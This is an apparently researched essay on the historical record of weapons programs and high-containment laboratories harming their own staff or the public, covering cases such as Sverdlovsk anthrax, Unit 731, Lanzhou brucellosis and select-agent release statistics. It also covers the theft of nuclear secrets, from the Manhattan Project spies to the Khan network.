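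Biosafety cabinets worked less well against diseases that can start from only a few organisms. *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents in unvaccinated laboratory workers* (Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues, 2004) compared infections before and after effective vaccines became available.

| Disease | Effective vaccine introduced | Infections per year before | Infections per year after |
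|---|---|---|---|
| Tularemia | 1959 | 15 | 1 |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis | 1963 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Q fever | 1965 | 3.4 | 0 |

The vaccines arrived in different years and each disease declined after its own vaccine, which suggests that a drop in the laboratory's work by the 1960s doesn't fully explain the decline. The rate of one form of tularemia also fell from 5.7 to 0.27 cases per 1,000 employees at risk, a measure that accounts for changes in staff numbers. It doesn't account for changes in what those employees were doing, so some of the improvement may still have come from safer or less frequent experiments.

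The National Research Council's 2011 report suggests that the cabinets disappointed partly because workers did not keep up their skill in using them. The council's 2010 report attributes all the recorded infections to human actions rather than to failures of the building's engineering.

That 2010 report also found no reported infections in the surrounding community, which is good evidence against a large outbreak but weaker evidence against isolated cases, since a mild case of Q fever in a nearby town could easily have been mistaken for influenza. Leaving aside the disputed San Francisco spraying, the first outsiders known to have died from Fort Detrick's bacteria were probably the victims of the 2001 anthrax letters, more than thirty years after the weapons program ended.

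### Smallpox at Aralsk

Nobody outside Russia knows when the Soviet biological program first infected one of its own staff. The earliest widely discussed accident, the 1971 smallpox outbreak, harmed outsiders. It began when a young scientist fell ill after a voyage on a research ship in the Aral Sea, and it spread in her home town of Aralsk, Kazakhstan.

A Soviet medical report from the time documents the patients, the three deaths and the mass vaccination that followed. It does not attribute the outbreak to a weapons test. That explanation rests on a newspaper interview that Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, gave thirty years later, and on an American analysis of the ship's route past Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the military tested biological weapons. Some specialists think the scientist caught smallpox ashore, at one of the ports where the ship stopped. The military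 was probably responsible for the outbreak, but this is less certain than the outbreak itself, which is well established.

### How investigators traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax

The evidence from Sverdlovsk is much stronger, even though the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak of April and May 1979 on contaminated meat. Meselson and colleagues went to the city in 1992 and rebuilt the list of victims from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and the names of 68 dead people whose families the Russian government had compensated. They also interviewed relatives and friends to find out where each patient had lived, worked and traveled in early April.

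Of the 66 patients whose daytime locations the team mapped, 57 had been in a strip about 4 kilometers long from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. People buy and share meat all over a city, so contaminated meat is very unlikely to have produced this pattern.

The cases of five army reservists helped to date the escape. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, but had attended daytime classes at the base beside the laboratory from Monday 2 April. If they breathed in the spores there, the escape happened no earlier than that morning and no later than 4 April, when the first patients fell ill.

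According to weather records from the city's airport, 2 April was the only day between the first class and the first illness when the wind blew along the strip. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometers from the laboratory. The team concluded that the spores had escaped from the laboratory during the day on 2 April.

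People kept falling ill for six weeks, which seemed hard to explain by a single day's exposure. American intelligence analysts had assumed that the later victims must have eaten infected meat. But experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease, so one day's exposure could explain all the cases. The National Security Archive recounts that Meselson had called the Soviet meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. His own fieldwork changed his mind.

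### How many people died at Sverdlovsk

The team arrived at its figure of 66 deaths by starting with the compensation list, removing three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and adding an unidentified man whose autopsy did. This figure can be checked against the cemetery section set aside for anthrax victims, where the investigators found 61 markers with names from the list and five with illegible or missing nameplates.

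Other counts of the deaths vary. Soviet doctors reported 64 in 1988, and the US Justice Department's summary of *Anthrax* (1999), by Guillemin, a member of Meselson's team, uses the same number. The National Security Archive says at least 68. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put the toll at about 105, and an article that put it at 1,000, a figure that goes back to rumors in an émigré newspaper. Alibek's memoir also gives 105, which he heard from a scientist who had been there.

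Some deaths may be missing from the list, so the total could be somewhat above 66. A total near 1,000 is very unlikely, because the investigators would have had to miss more than 900 deaths despite consulting relatives, pathologists and graves. The number of survivors is much less certain. Meselson's team confirmed 11, while the Soviet doctors' account implied 32.

The explanation for the escape comes from the recollections of former members of the program, who have said that maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. Alibek gives a detailed version, but he places these events on the last Friday in March, three days before the reservists arrived. If the reservists caught anthrax at the base, he had the wrong day, though he may still be right about the kind of mistake.

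Russian officials have contradicted each other about the cause of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. President Boris Yeltsin, who was the regional Communist Party chief at the time, acknowledged in 1992 that military work had caused it. In 1998 a Russian general denied this again, partly because foreign scientists had found several strains of anthrax in the victims' tissue. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) found no mixture of strains in the two victims whose samples were sequenced, and no sign of genetic engineering. That doesn't rule out a mixture in other victims, but a laboratory that kept several strains would explain one at least as well as infected meat would.

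Manheim and Lewis call Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons program since 1975. The best-known later case is the death of Nikolai Ustinov in 1988, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Alibek. Ustinov worked at Vector, a virus laboratory in Siberia. Alibek says Ustinov accidentally pricked himself with a needle while working with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. He died within about three weeks. Alibek also says the program kept the virus from Ustinov's body and adopted it as a new strain. Russian doctors have since described a separate laboratory infection with Marburg, which makes the accident easier to believe but doesn't confirm the rest of Alibek's account.

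### Unit 731

Japan's program began by deliberately harming captives. Its founder, the army doctor Shiro Ishii, was experimenting on prisoners in occupied Manchuria by the early 1930s, before Unit 731 had its permanent headquarters. American scientists who interviewed 22 members of the program after the war learned of about 1,000 autopsies, most on people exposed to anthrax, according to Franz and colleagues. Many historians estimate that at least 3,000 prisoners died at the main site, a figure from a Japanese officer's testimony at a Soviet trial in 1949. No complete record exists because staff burned files and blew up buildings as the war ended.

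From 1940 the program also attacked Chinese towns. Plague killed about 100 people in the port of Ningbo that autumn. In 2002 a Tokyo court found that Japan had used biological weapons in China and had killed many residents, but it denied the plaintiffs compensation. Estimates of total Chinese deaths range from the thousands to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because plague and cholera also spread naturally through wartime China, and investigators often can't tell which outbreaks the program caused.

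The weapons also harmed Japanese troops. During a 1942 campaign in Zhejiang province, soldiers advanced into an area that their own side had contaminated. More than 10,000 reportedly fell ill and about 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. These figures come from a captured Japanese soldier, who said under interrogation that he had seen them at a headquarters in Nanjing. If he was right, this episode killed about 25 times as many people as the Sverdlovsk accident.

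That would make it the worst self-inflicted disaster of any known biological program, but it is weak evidence that such programs harm their creators first. The soldiers had not made the weapons, and they died at least two years after the program first harmed Chinese towns and roughly a decade after it first harmed prisoners. Their share of the deaths depends on which estimate of the other victims is right. The 1,700 soldiers would be about a third of the total if the only other deaths were the 3,000 prisoners and the dead of Ningbo, but less than 1 percent if 200,000 Chinese people died.

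Staff are the first to meet a hazard only if they do the risky work themselves. Ishii's staff forced prisoners to take much of that risk. Some staff also caught diseases, but the prisoners had no protection and were never meant to survive. In such a program, a low accident rate among staff would not show that the work was safe. After the war, the United States granted the scientists amnesty in return for their data, so most of them also escaped punishment.

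### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private group to have made chemical weapons and killed many people with them. Its first serious sarin casualty appears to have been one of its own members, Tomomitsu Niimi, who nearly died in December 1993 during a failed attempt to kill the leader of another religious organization. A doctor in the cult saved him.

Six months later the cult released sarin in Matsumoto, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway. The attacks killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. Members later described other poisonings and leaks in the cult's workshops, but none is known to have killed a member. Most of this comes from trial evidence and interviews with prisoners, who had reasons to misrepresent their roles but little to gain from inventing their own injuries.

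### Who came first

| Program | First known harm to staff | First known harm to others | Deaths | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German gas, First World War | December 1914 | April 1915 | At least 1 on the staff; about 90,000 soldiers from all sides' gas | Records |
| German tabun, to 1945 | Early 1937 | Forced laborers, date unknown | At least 10 workers | Records and postwar histories |
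| American biological | By 1944 | None confirmed before 1969 | 3 staff | Records |
| Soviet biological | 1979 or earlier | 1971, if Aralsk counts | At least 66 at Sverdlovsk, mostly neighbors | Records for the deaths, memoirs for the causes |
| Japanese biological | Unknown | Early 1930s | Thousands or more, nearly all outsiders | Mostly testimony |
| Soviet Novichok | 1987 | 1995 | 1 chemist; at least 3 outsiders | Testimony, then police and court records |
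| Aum Shinrikyo (sarin) | December 1993 | June 1994 | More than 20 outsiders | Trials and interviews |

Five of the seven programs harmed their own staff before their enemies, if Sackur counts as a victim of the gas program. The list favors programs with famous accidents and leaves out most of the British, French and Iraqi work, so five in seven is not a reliable estimate for a new program.

Accidents did little to stop these programs. Haber was at Ypres less than three weeks after chlorine injured him. Aum kept making sarin after it nearly killed Niimi. After Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union built a new anthrax plant in a remote part of Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons in 220 days.

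## How often do high-containment laboratories infect staff or release pathogens?

American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens report a few hundred releases a year. Usually no more than one or two of these infect anyone, and since 2003 no regulated American laboratory has reported an infection spreading to the public. The best-known civilian escapes happened in other countries. The largest, at a Chinese vaccine factory in 2019, infected more than 10,000 people.

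Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, to 4, for often deadly microbes such as Ebola virus. "High containment" means levels 3 and 4. In level 3 laboratories, air flows inward and staff handle microbes inside filtered cabinets. Level 4 laboratories add sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

### What American laboratories report

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that keep any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered organizations, and 8,902 people had permission to handle the agents. Seventy-seven percent of the organizations had approval to work at biosafety level 3, and 3 percent had approval to work at level 4.

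Every laboratory, registered or not, must report a theft, loss or release of a listed agent. The program counts an agent as released if it gets past the first barrier around it or exposes a worker. A spill on the floor beside a safety cabinet counts as a release, even if the agent never leaves the room.

In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. The missing material was later found in one of the nine losses, and the other eight were record-keeping problems. None of the releases made anyone ill.

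Of the 273 releases, 83 came from the 230 registered organizations, or roughly one for every three organizations. Dividing all 273 releases by 230 would overstate that rate, because the other 190 came from unregistered laboratories. These were mainly in hospitals and diagnostic services, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench before anyone knows what it contains. Unregistered laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, so most of the exposures happened outside the laboratories built to contain dangerous pathogens.

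Older figures include more infections. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. According to *Pathogen Security*, a review of the American rules, laboratories made 3,412 transfers in those years and reported 88 losses and no thefts. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a fungus sample that a shipping company had destroyed by mistake.

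About 10,600 people were approved to handle select agents in 2010. If that number held for all seven years, there was one infection per year for every 6,800 approved people. The rate for people who worked at the bench every day was probably higher, because many approved people handled the agents only occasionally.

It isn't clear that this rate has fallen since. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded one illness from 215 releases in 2023 and none in 2024. At the earlier rate, a workforce of the present size would average two or three illnesses over two years, but chance alone would produce one or none about a quarter of the time.

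The number of reports is a poor guide to safety. HHS and USDA, the two departments that run the program, told Congress that they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and December 2006. So at least 644 of the 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 came after 2006. Laboratories probably began to report events they had previously kept to themselves, rather than suddenly becoming many times more dangerous in 2007.

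A scandal at Texas A&M University probably contributed. In 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes recurring fevers, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne microbes. The university did not report the infection. The Sunshine Project, a campaign group, uncovered it in 2007 through a records request, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

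The program's record of no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 also depends on which microbes the program covers. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain. The strain was exempt from the select agent rules because experts considered it harmless, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed iron disorder that probably made him vulnerable. The rules don't cover the virus that causes COVID-19 either, except for certain hybrids with the original SARS virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no other federal law imposes enforceable penalties for unsafe laboratory work in general.

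### Canada's broader count

Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures to a much wider range of microbes, including common ones such as *Salmonella*. Few countries have any such requirement, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed incidents from 2016 to 2022 that exposed 781 people. Twenty-five of those people had confirmed or suspected infections, and three more developed antibodies. The yearly license counts add up to 6,795 license-years, so there was one exposure incident per 19 license-years and one confirmed or suspected infection per 272.

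These rates mostly describe ordinary laboratories. In 2024, 93 percent of Canadian licenses covered only microbes in risk group 2, which pose a moderate risk to individuals and a low risk to the public. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) found 262 incidents per 1,000 licenses in government public health laboratories and 157 in hospitals. Private companies had averaged fewer than 12 in earlier years. Handling cultures outside a safety cabinet was a common factor, which fits the American pattern of exposures during diagnostic work.

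| Reporting system | Incidents | People infected | Known spread to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004–2010 | 639 releases | 11 | None |
| United States, 2023 | 215 releases | 1 | None |
| United States, 2024 | 273 releases | 0 | None |
| Canada, 2016–2022 | 361 exposures | 25, including suspected cases | Not reported |
| Canada, 2024 | 71 exposures | 3, including suspected cases | Not reported |

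About 1 in 58 American releases led to an infection in the earlier period, compared with 1 in 14 Canadian exposures. Canadian laboratories are not necessarily more dangerous, because the Canadian figures include suspected infections and exclude incidents in which investigators decided that nobody had been exposed. The American totals include many such incidents. Both countries also prevent some infections by treating people quickly after an exposure. In Canada, 28 percent of exposed people received preventive drugs or vaccines within a week.

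### What published cases add

Reporting systems give rates but few details. Published cases give details but no rates.

Manheim and Lewis list 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016, all involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. They left out infections that health workers caught while treating patients in natural outbreaks, and many laboratory infections with less dangerous microbes. Six of the incidents are deliberate attacks, uses in war or alleged tests on people. The rest are mainly accidents, most of them in American research laboratories.

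Many of those accidents had simple causes. In 2004 Antonina Presnyakova, a researcher at the Russian laboratory Vector, died after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus. Others happened because people were wrong about what they were handling. Researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax they believed was dead, and discovered their error when 49 of the mice quickly died. At Boston University, three workers caught tularemia from what they thought was a harmless strain. In a few cases nobody seems to have made a mistake. An Australian researcher caught dengue from a mosquito bite in 2011 despite wearing the right protective equipment.

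The timing of the incidents shows that the list depends heavily on who was looking for them. Twenty-eight of the 71 occurred between 2003 and 2006, when the Sunshine Project's records requests covered American universities. Research on possible bioterror agents also grew quickly in those years, so some of the increase may be real. Medical journals alone would have revealed few of the incidents. Manheim and Lewis found only three of their 71 in a review of journal reports published in 2019.

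An anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories covering 2007 to 2012 found 74 to 95 infections in addition to the three already on the public record. Between 19 and 26 of the additional infections involved microbes from the second most dangerous group.

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched more widely and included less dangerous microbes. They found 309 infections and eight deaths. Half of the infections came from one type of *Salmonella*, and 109 were part of a single American outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories, which also sickened children who lived with them. Only three infections involved the most dangerous group of microbes.

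Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 percent of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. Klotz, using American reports from level 3 laboratories, attributes between two-thirds and four-fifths of potential exposures to human error. These shares are similar, but "human error" includes both carelessness by workers and managers allowing too little time for a job, and more training reduces only the carelessness.

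*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) reports 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review, although the period was only about three years longer.

Published cases are also much more serious than typical ones. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,126 incidents worldwide, of which 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. The American releases in the table total 1,127, and none led to an outbreak. Older incidents in the worldwide collection happened under worse safety standards, but much of the difference must come from selection, because a laboratory accident that infects nobody seldom appears in a journal.

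### Four escapes that reached the public

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox in September 1978, after the disease had stopped spreading naturally. She is the last person known to have died of it. Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus and apparently never entered it. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably traveled through a service duct, but a court acquitted the university of safety charges after experts disputed that route. Nobody has established how Parker caught the disease.

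The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next ten months, the virus infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The first was a student in Singapore who was working on West Nile virus and did not know that the SARS virus had contaminated the sample. In Taiwan, a researcher at a level 4 laboratory caught it while cleaning up a spill. Neither infected anyone else, though health officials traced 84 contacts in one case and 74 in the other.

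The outbreak in Beijing was worse. Researchers at the National Institute of Virology had taken virus they believed they had killed into a less secure laboratory. One researcher infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 exposed people.

American data would not have predicted this cluster. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower rate of one infection per 500 laboratory-years, three accidents in ten months would require around 1,800 laboratories, and far fewer can have been working with live SARS virus. Choosing the worst cluster after the fact exaggerates the difference, but the episode suggests that laboratories hurrying to take up an unfamiliar pathogen have more accidents than established ones.

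In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs but hardly ever people, broke out on farms near Pirbright, in southern England, where a government institute and a vaccine company shared a site and a drainage system. The virus closely matched a 1967 strain that both organizations used. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old pipes on its way to the final disinfection stage. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the pipes, although everyone knew that the first stage of treatment did not kill all the virus. The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry more than £100 million, but a count of human infections would not include it.

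The Lanzhou accident was by far the largest of the four. In July and August 2019, a factory in the Chinese city used expired disinfectant to treat waste gas from making brucellosis vaccine for animals. Bacteria survived, and the wind carried them over the neighborhood. Blacksell and colleagues report 10,528 infections, 34 times as many as all the laboratory-acquired infections they found for 2000 to 2021. Officials identified cases through antibody tests, so some of those people may never have felt ill.

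As at Sverdlovsk, the plant was growing bacteria in bulk, and the treatment of its exhaust failed. Both accidents exposed thousands of people at once because large quantities of bacteria escaped into the air. A research laboratory with a few test tubes could not easily cause a release that large, but it could infect a worker with a disease that spreads from person to person. Staff infection rates are a reasonable guide to the risk of such an infection, but they are almost no help in estimating the risk of a large airborne release.

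### Two epidemics of disputed origin

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 25, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before. Its genes closely matched those of strains from around 1950. It would have picked up many more mutations if it had been passing between people since then, so someone had almost certainly kept it in a freezer.

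Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, and they list the event as an accident. But the virus may have come from a vaccine trial that used live virus, a laboratory escape or, less plausibly, a deliberate release. A trial would count as a vaccine failure rather than a containment failure, because doctors would have given people the virus on purpose. Nobody has identified a laboratory, so the accident can't be assigned to a type of facility or work.

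The origin of COVID-19 is less certain still. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with laboratories that studied bat coronaviruses and a market that sold live wild animals. Official assessments published in 2025 disagreed:

- In January the Central Intelligence Agency said a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but it had low confidence in that judgment.
- In March German newspapers reported that the country's foreign intelligence service had privately put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent in 2020.
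- In April the White House published a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. The Chinese government rejected this in a policy paper the same month.
- In June an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favored a spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided early genetic sequences and information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

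Some American agencies had earlier favored a natural origin, also with low confidence. These judgments rest on overlapping evidence, much of it secret, so they are not independent.

An analyst can count an uncertain case as a fraction of an accident, adding 0.3 to the total if a laboratory origin seems 30 percent likely. This would barely change the estimated frequency of accidents but would greatly increase their average severity. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Even a 1 percent chance of a laboratory origin would add 150,000 expected deaths, compared with 81 deaths in the worldwide collection of 1,126 incidents. Any figure for deaths per laboratory accident therefore depends almost entirely on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, which remains unsettled.

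### Predicting the next escape

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that it had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Critics asked how likely such a virus was to escape and start a pandemic, and the published estimates differ by a factor of millions.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk of a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection, such as their 0.2 percent per laboratory per year, by the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak. They took a range of 5 to 60 percent for the second probability from earlier models. These figures imply one pandemic in roughly 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

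Klotz and Edward Sylvester (2012) applied a similar rate, 0.3 percent per laboratory per year, to 42 institutions they believed were working with potential pandemic pathogens. At that rate, the institutions together would have an 80 percent chance of at least one escape in about 13 years. Leaving COVID-19 aside, nobody has confirmed an escape of this kind since 2012. That is only weak evidence against the estimate, which implied a 20 percent chance of no escape over the full 13 years. Klotz later suggested that an escaped virus resembling bird flu might have a 15 percent chance of starting a pandemic, a figure based partly on the simulations by Merler and colleagues.

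Fouchier replied in 2015 that averages from American laboratories did not apply to his own. The infections in the American data came from bacteria and a fungus, not influenza. His staff worked in an enhanced level 3 facility, handled infected animals in sealed cabinets and were vaccinated against H5N1. Anyone exposed would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. After adjusting for these precautions, he estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

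Fouchier had good reason to estimate a lower rate, because a laboratory with vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets should have fewer infections than average, and an infection rate for *Brucella* may be a poor guide to influenza. But the choice of microbe explains only a small part of the gap between the estimates. Most of the gap arises because Fouchier multiplied the effects of many precautions together.

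That multiplication works only if the precautions fail independently. Six precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it a millionfold, unless one mistake can defeat several of them at once. In Beijing, for example, researchers took live SARS virus out of high containment because they thought it was dead. In early 2014, an American government laboratory accidentally mixed H5N1 into samples of a milder bird flu and sent them to a poultry laboratory in Georgia. The staff there did not know they had H5N1, so they had no reason to take the precautions it required. If such mistakes caused a pandemic even once in a million laboratory-years, the true rate would be at least 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

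## How often were weapons secrets, materials and tools stolen from the programs that made them?

At least six of the nine nuclear-armed states have lost secrets about designing bombs or enriching uranium. Confirmed thefts of bomb material are rarer and have involved much less than a bomb requires. In the clearest case of a stolen weapon damaging its maker's own side, hacking tools leaked from an American intelligence agency, and attackers built one of them into programs that disrupted British hospitals and American companies.

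Thefts are harder to count than accidents because a spy can copy a drawing and return the original without anyone noticing. Many of the thefts described here were discovered years later, often by chance.

### The Manhattan Project's spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the American bomb program in 1943 as a member of the British team. Britain vouched for him, and the Americans made no further inquiry, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Fuchs first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, where, as a senior theorist, he could attend technical meetings across the laboratory, according to *Oscar Seborer* by the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020). He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium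 bomb, which used explosives to squeeze its core until it went critical.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, offered his help to Soviet intelligence in late 1944 and also described the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who made molds for the bomb's explosive charges, passed on sketches of the molds and a diagram of the bomb. Laboratory rules were supposed to limit people like Greenglass to the information their jobs required, but the Joint Committee concluded from his testimony that he had learned far more.

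George Koval, a trained agent of Soviet military intelligence, was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and returned to the United States under his own name in 1940. The US Army drafted him and made him a radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge, a job that came with top-secret clearance and took him all over the site, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. In 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the initiator, the part that starts the bomb's chain reaction.

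A Russian military newspaper reported in 2007 that the first Soviet bomb used an initiator made to Koval's "recipe". The newspaper made the claim when President Vladimir Putin gave Koval a posthumous medal, and Fuchs had also described the initiator, so Koval's contribution is uncertain.

| Spy | Position | Spying by | Investigators' first firm lead | Publicly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist | 1941, in Britain | 1949 | 1950 |
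| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | 1944 | 1950 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | 1945 | 1950 | 1950 |
| George Koval | Army radiation safety officer | 1944 | Mid-1950s | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | 1946 | 1955 | 2019 |
| Allan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | 1945 | 1945 | 1946 |

May's case was short because a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed May. Fuchs and Hall came under suspicion when American codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed, but Hall did not, and prosecutors never charged Hall because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read the cables.

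Seborer, who worked on the bomb's detonating circuits, went undetected even longer. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports, from declassified files, that he had already moved to Moscow when the FBI learned about him from an informant inside the American Communist Party. Nobody has found a record of what he gave the Soviet Union, and Carr thinks it was of limited value.

Officials at the time had little idea of the scale of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* recounts that the Manhattan Project's internal history credited its agents with preventing "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Investigators did identify some spies during the war, including the chemist Clarence Hiskey, whom the Army removed by calling him up and posting him to the far north. But in April 1951 the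 Joint Committee could list only three project employees, Fuchs, May and Greenglass, who had definitely passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The list did not include Seborer, who was still working for the US Navy that month.

### How much time the secrets saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, had together saved the Soviet program at least 18 months. Neither Dean nor the committee had access to Soviet records. The historian David Holloway, who later interviewed leading Soviet bomb scientists, believes that espionage saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie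 Corporation of New York (1995).

In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway said that spies gave the Soviet Union the American plutonium bomb design. Soviet scientists were under pressure to finish quickly, so they followed that design for their first bomb, tested in August 1949. Fuchs also warned them that plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, a serious problem for a bomb designer. They could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium to study.

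But a design was of little use without fissile material. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. It later had to shut down its first plutonium production reactor for a year, and it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says Soviet engineers pursued every enrichment method, although the Joint Committee assumed that stolen information let them avoid America's costly false starts. The Soviets found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Their project's scientific director reportedly said that it saved a year in building their first experimental reactor.

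In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter than its earlier copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful. This suggests that spying saved about two years, or somewhat more if the designers learned a lot from building the copy first.

### How centrifuge designs traveled

Enrichment secrets spread to more countries than any bomb design. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on gas centrifuges, which separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones by rapidly spinning uranium gas. One of the scientists, Gernot Zippe, went home to Austria in 1956. He later rebuilt the Soviet machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and West German engineers then developed it further.

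In the early 1970s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up a joint company, URENCO, to use centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. In 1972, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for URENCO's Dutch partner hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and a few months later Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his services. That autumn he spent 16 days at URENCO's plant in Almelo, where his job was to translate German documents about its most advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He went on leave to Pakistan in December 1975 and never came back. He had taken centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

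Frits Veerman, who shared an office with Khan, warned the firm about him. The Dutch security service was watching Khan by 1975, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work that October. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could monitor him. No released American document confirms this. If Lubbers was right, the theft succeeded mainly because officials who had detected Khan chose to wait.

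Khan ran Pakistan's enrichment program, which produced uranium for the bombs the country tested in 1998. From 1987 his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. Western intelligence agencies had infiltrated the network by about 2000, but it kept operating until October 2003, when officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day. He later retracted his confession and said the government had pressured him.

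Libya also handed over drawings of a nuclear warhead in bags from an Islamabad tailor's shop. American officials said some of the text was in Chinese. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, and Khan's network sold it to Libya.

The theft did little direct harm to URENCO's owners. It created new dangers mainly for other countries, beginning with India. A count of thefts therefore measures how often programs lost control of secrets, not how often the losses hurt them.

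### The dispute over the W88

A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen classified information about seven American nuclear warheads. One was the W88, a compact and powerful warhead for submarine missiles. The Cox Report claimed that China's next generation of weapons would use the stolen information.

Much of the evidence about the W88 warhead came from a Chinese document dated 1988, which a man gave to American intelligence in 1995. The document contained accurate measurements of the warhead. The CIA came to believe that Chinese intelligence had sent the man, although nobody has explained why China would reveal what it knew. The leak could have come from many places, because documents with similar details had gone to hundreds of addresses in the government, the armed forces and industry.

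In an April 1999 assessment, American intelligence agencies agreed with part of the committee's case. They found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably helped it develop smaller warheads. But they could not tell whether China had obtained full design documents or blueprints, and they concluded that it had also learned from published sources and its own research. Specialists at Stanford University criticized the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

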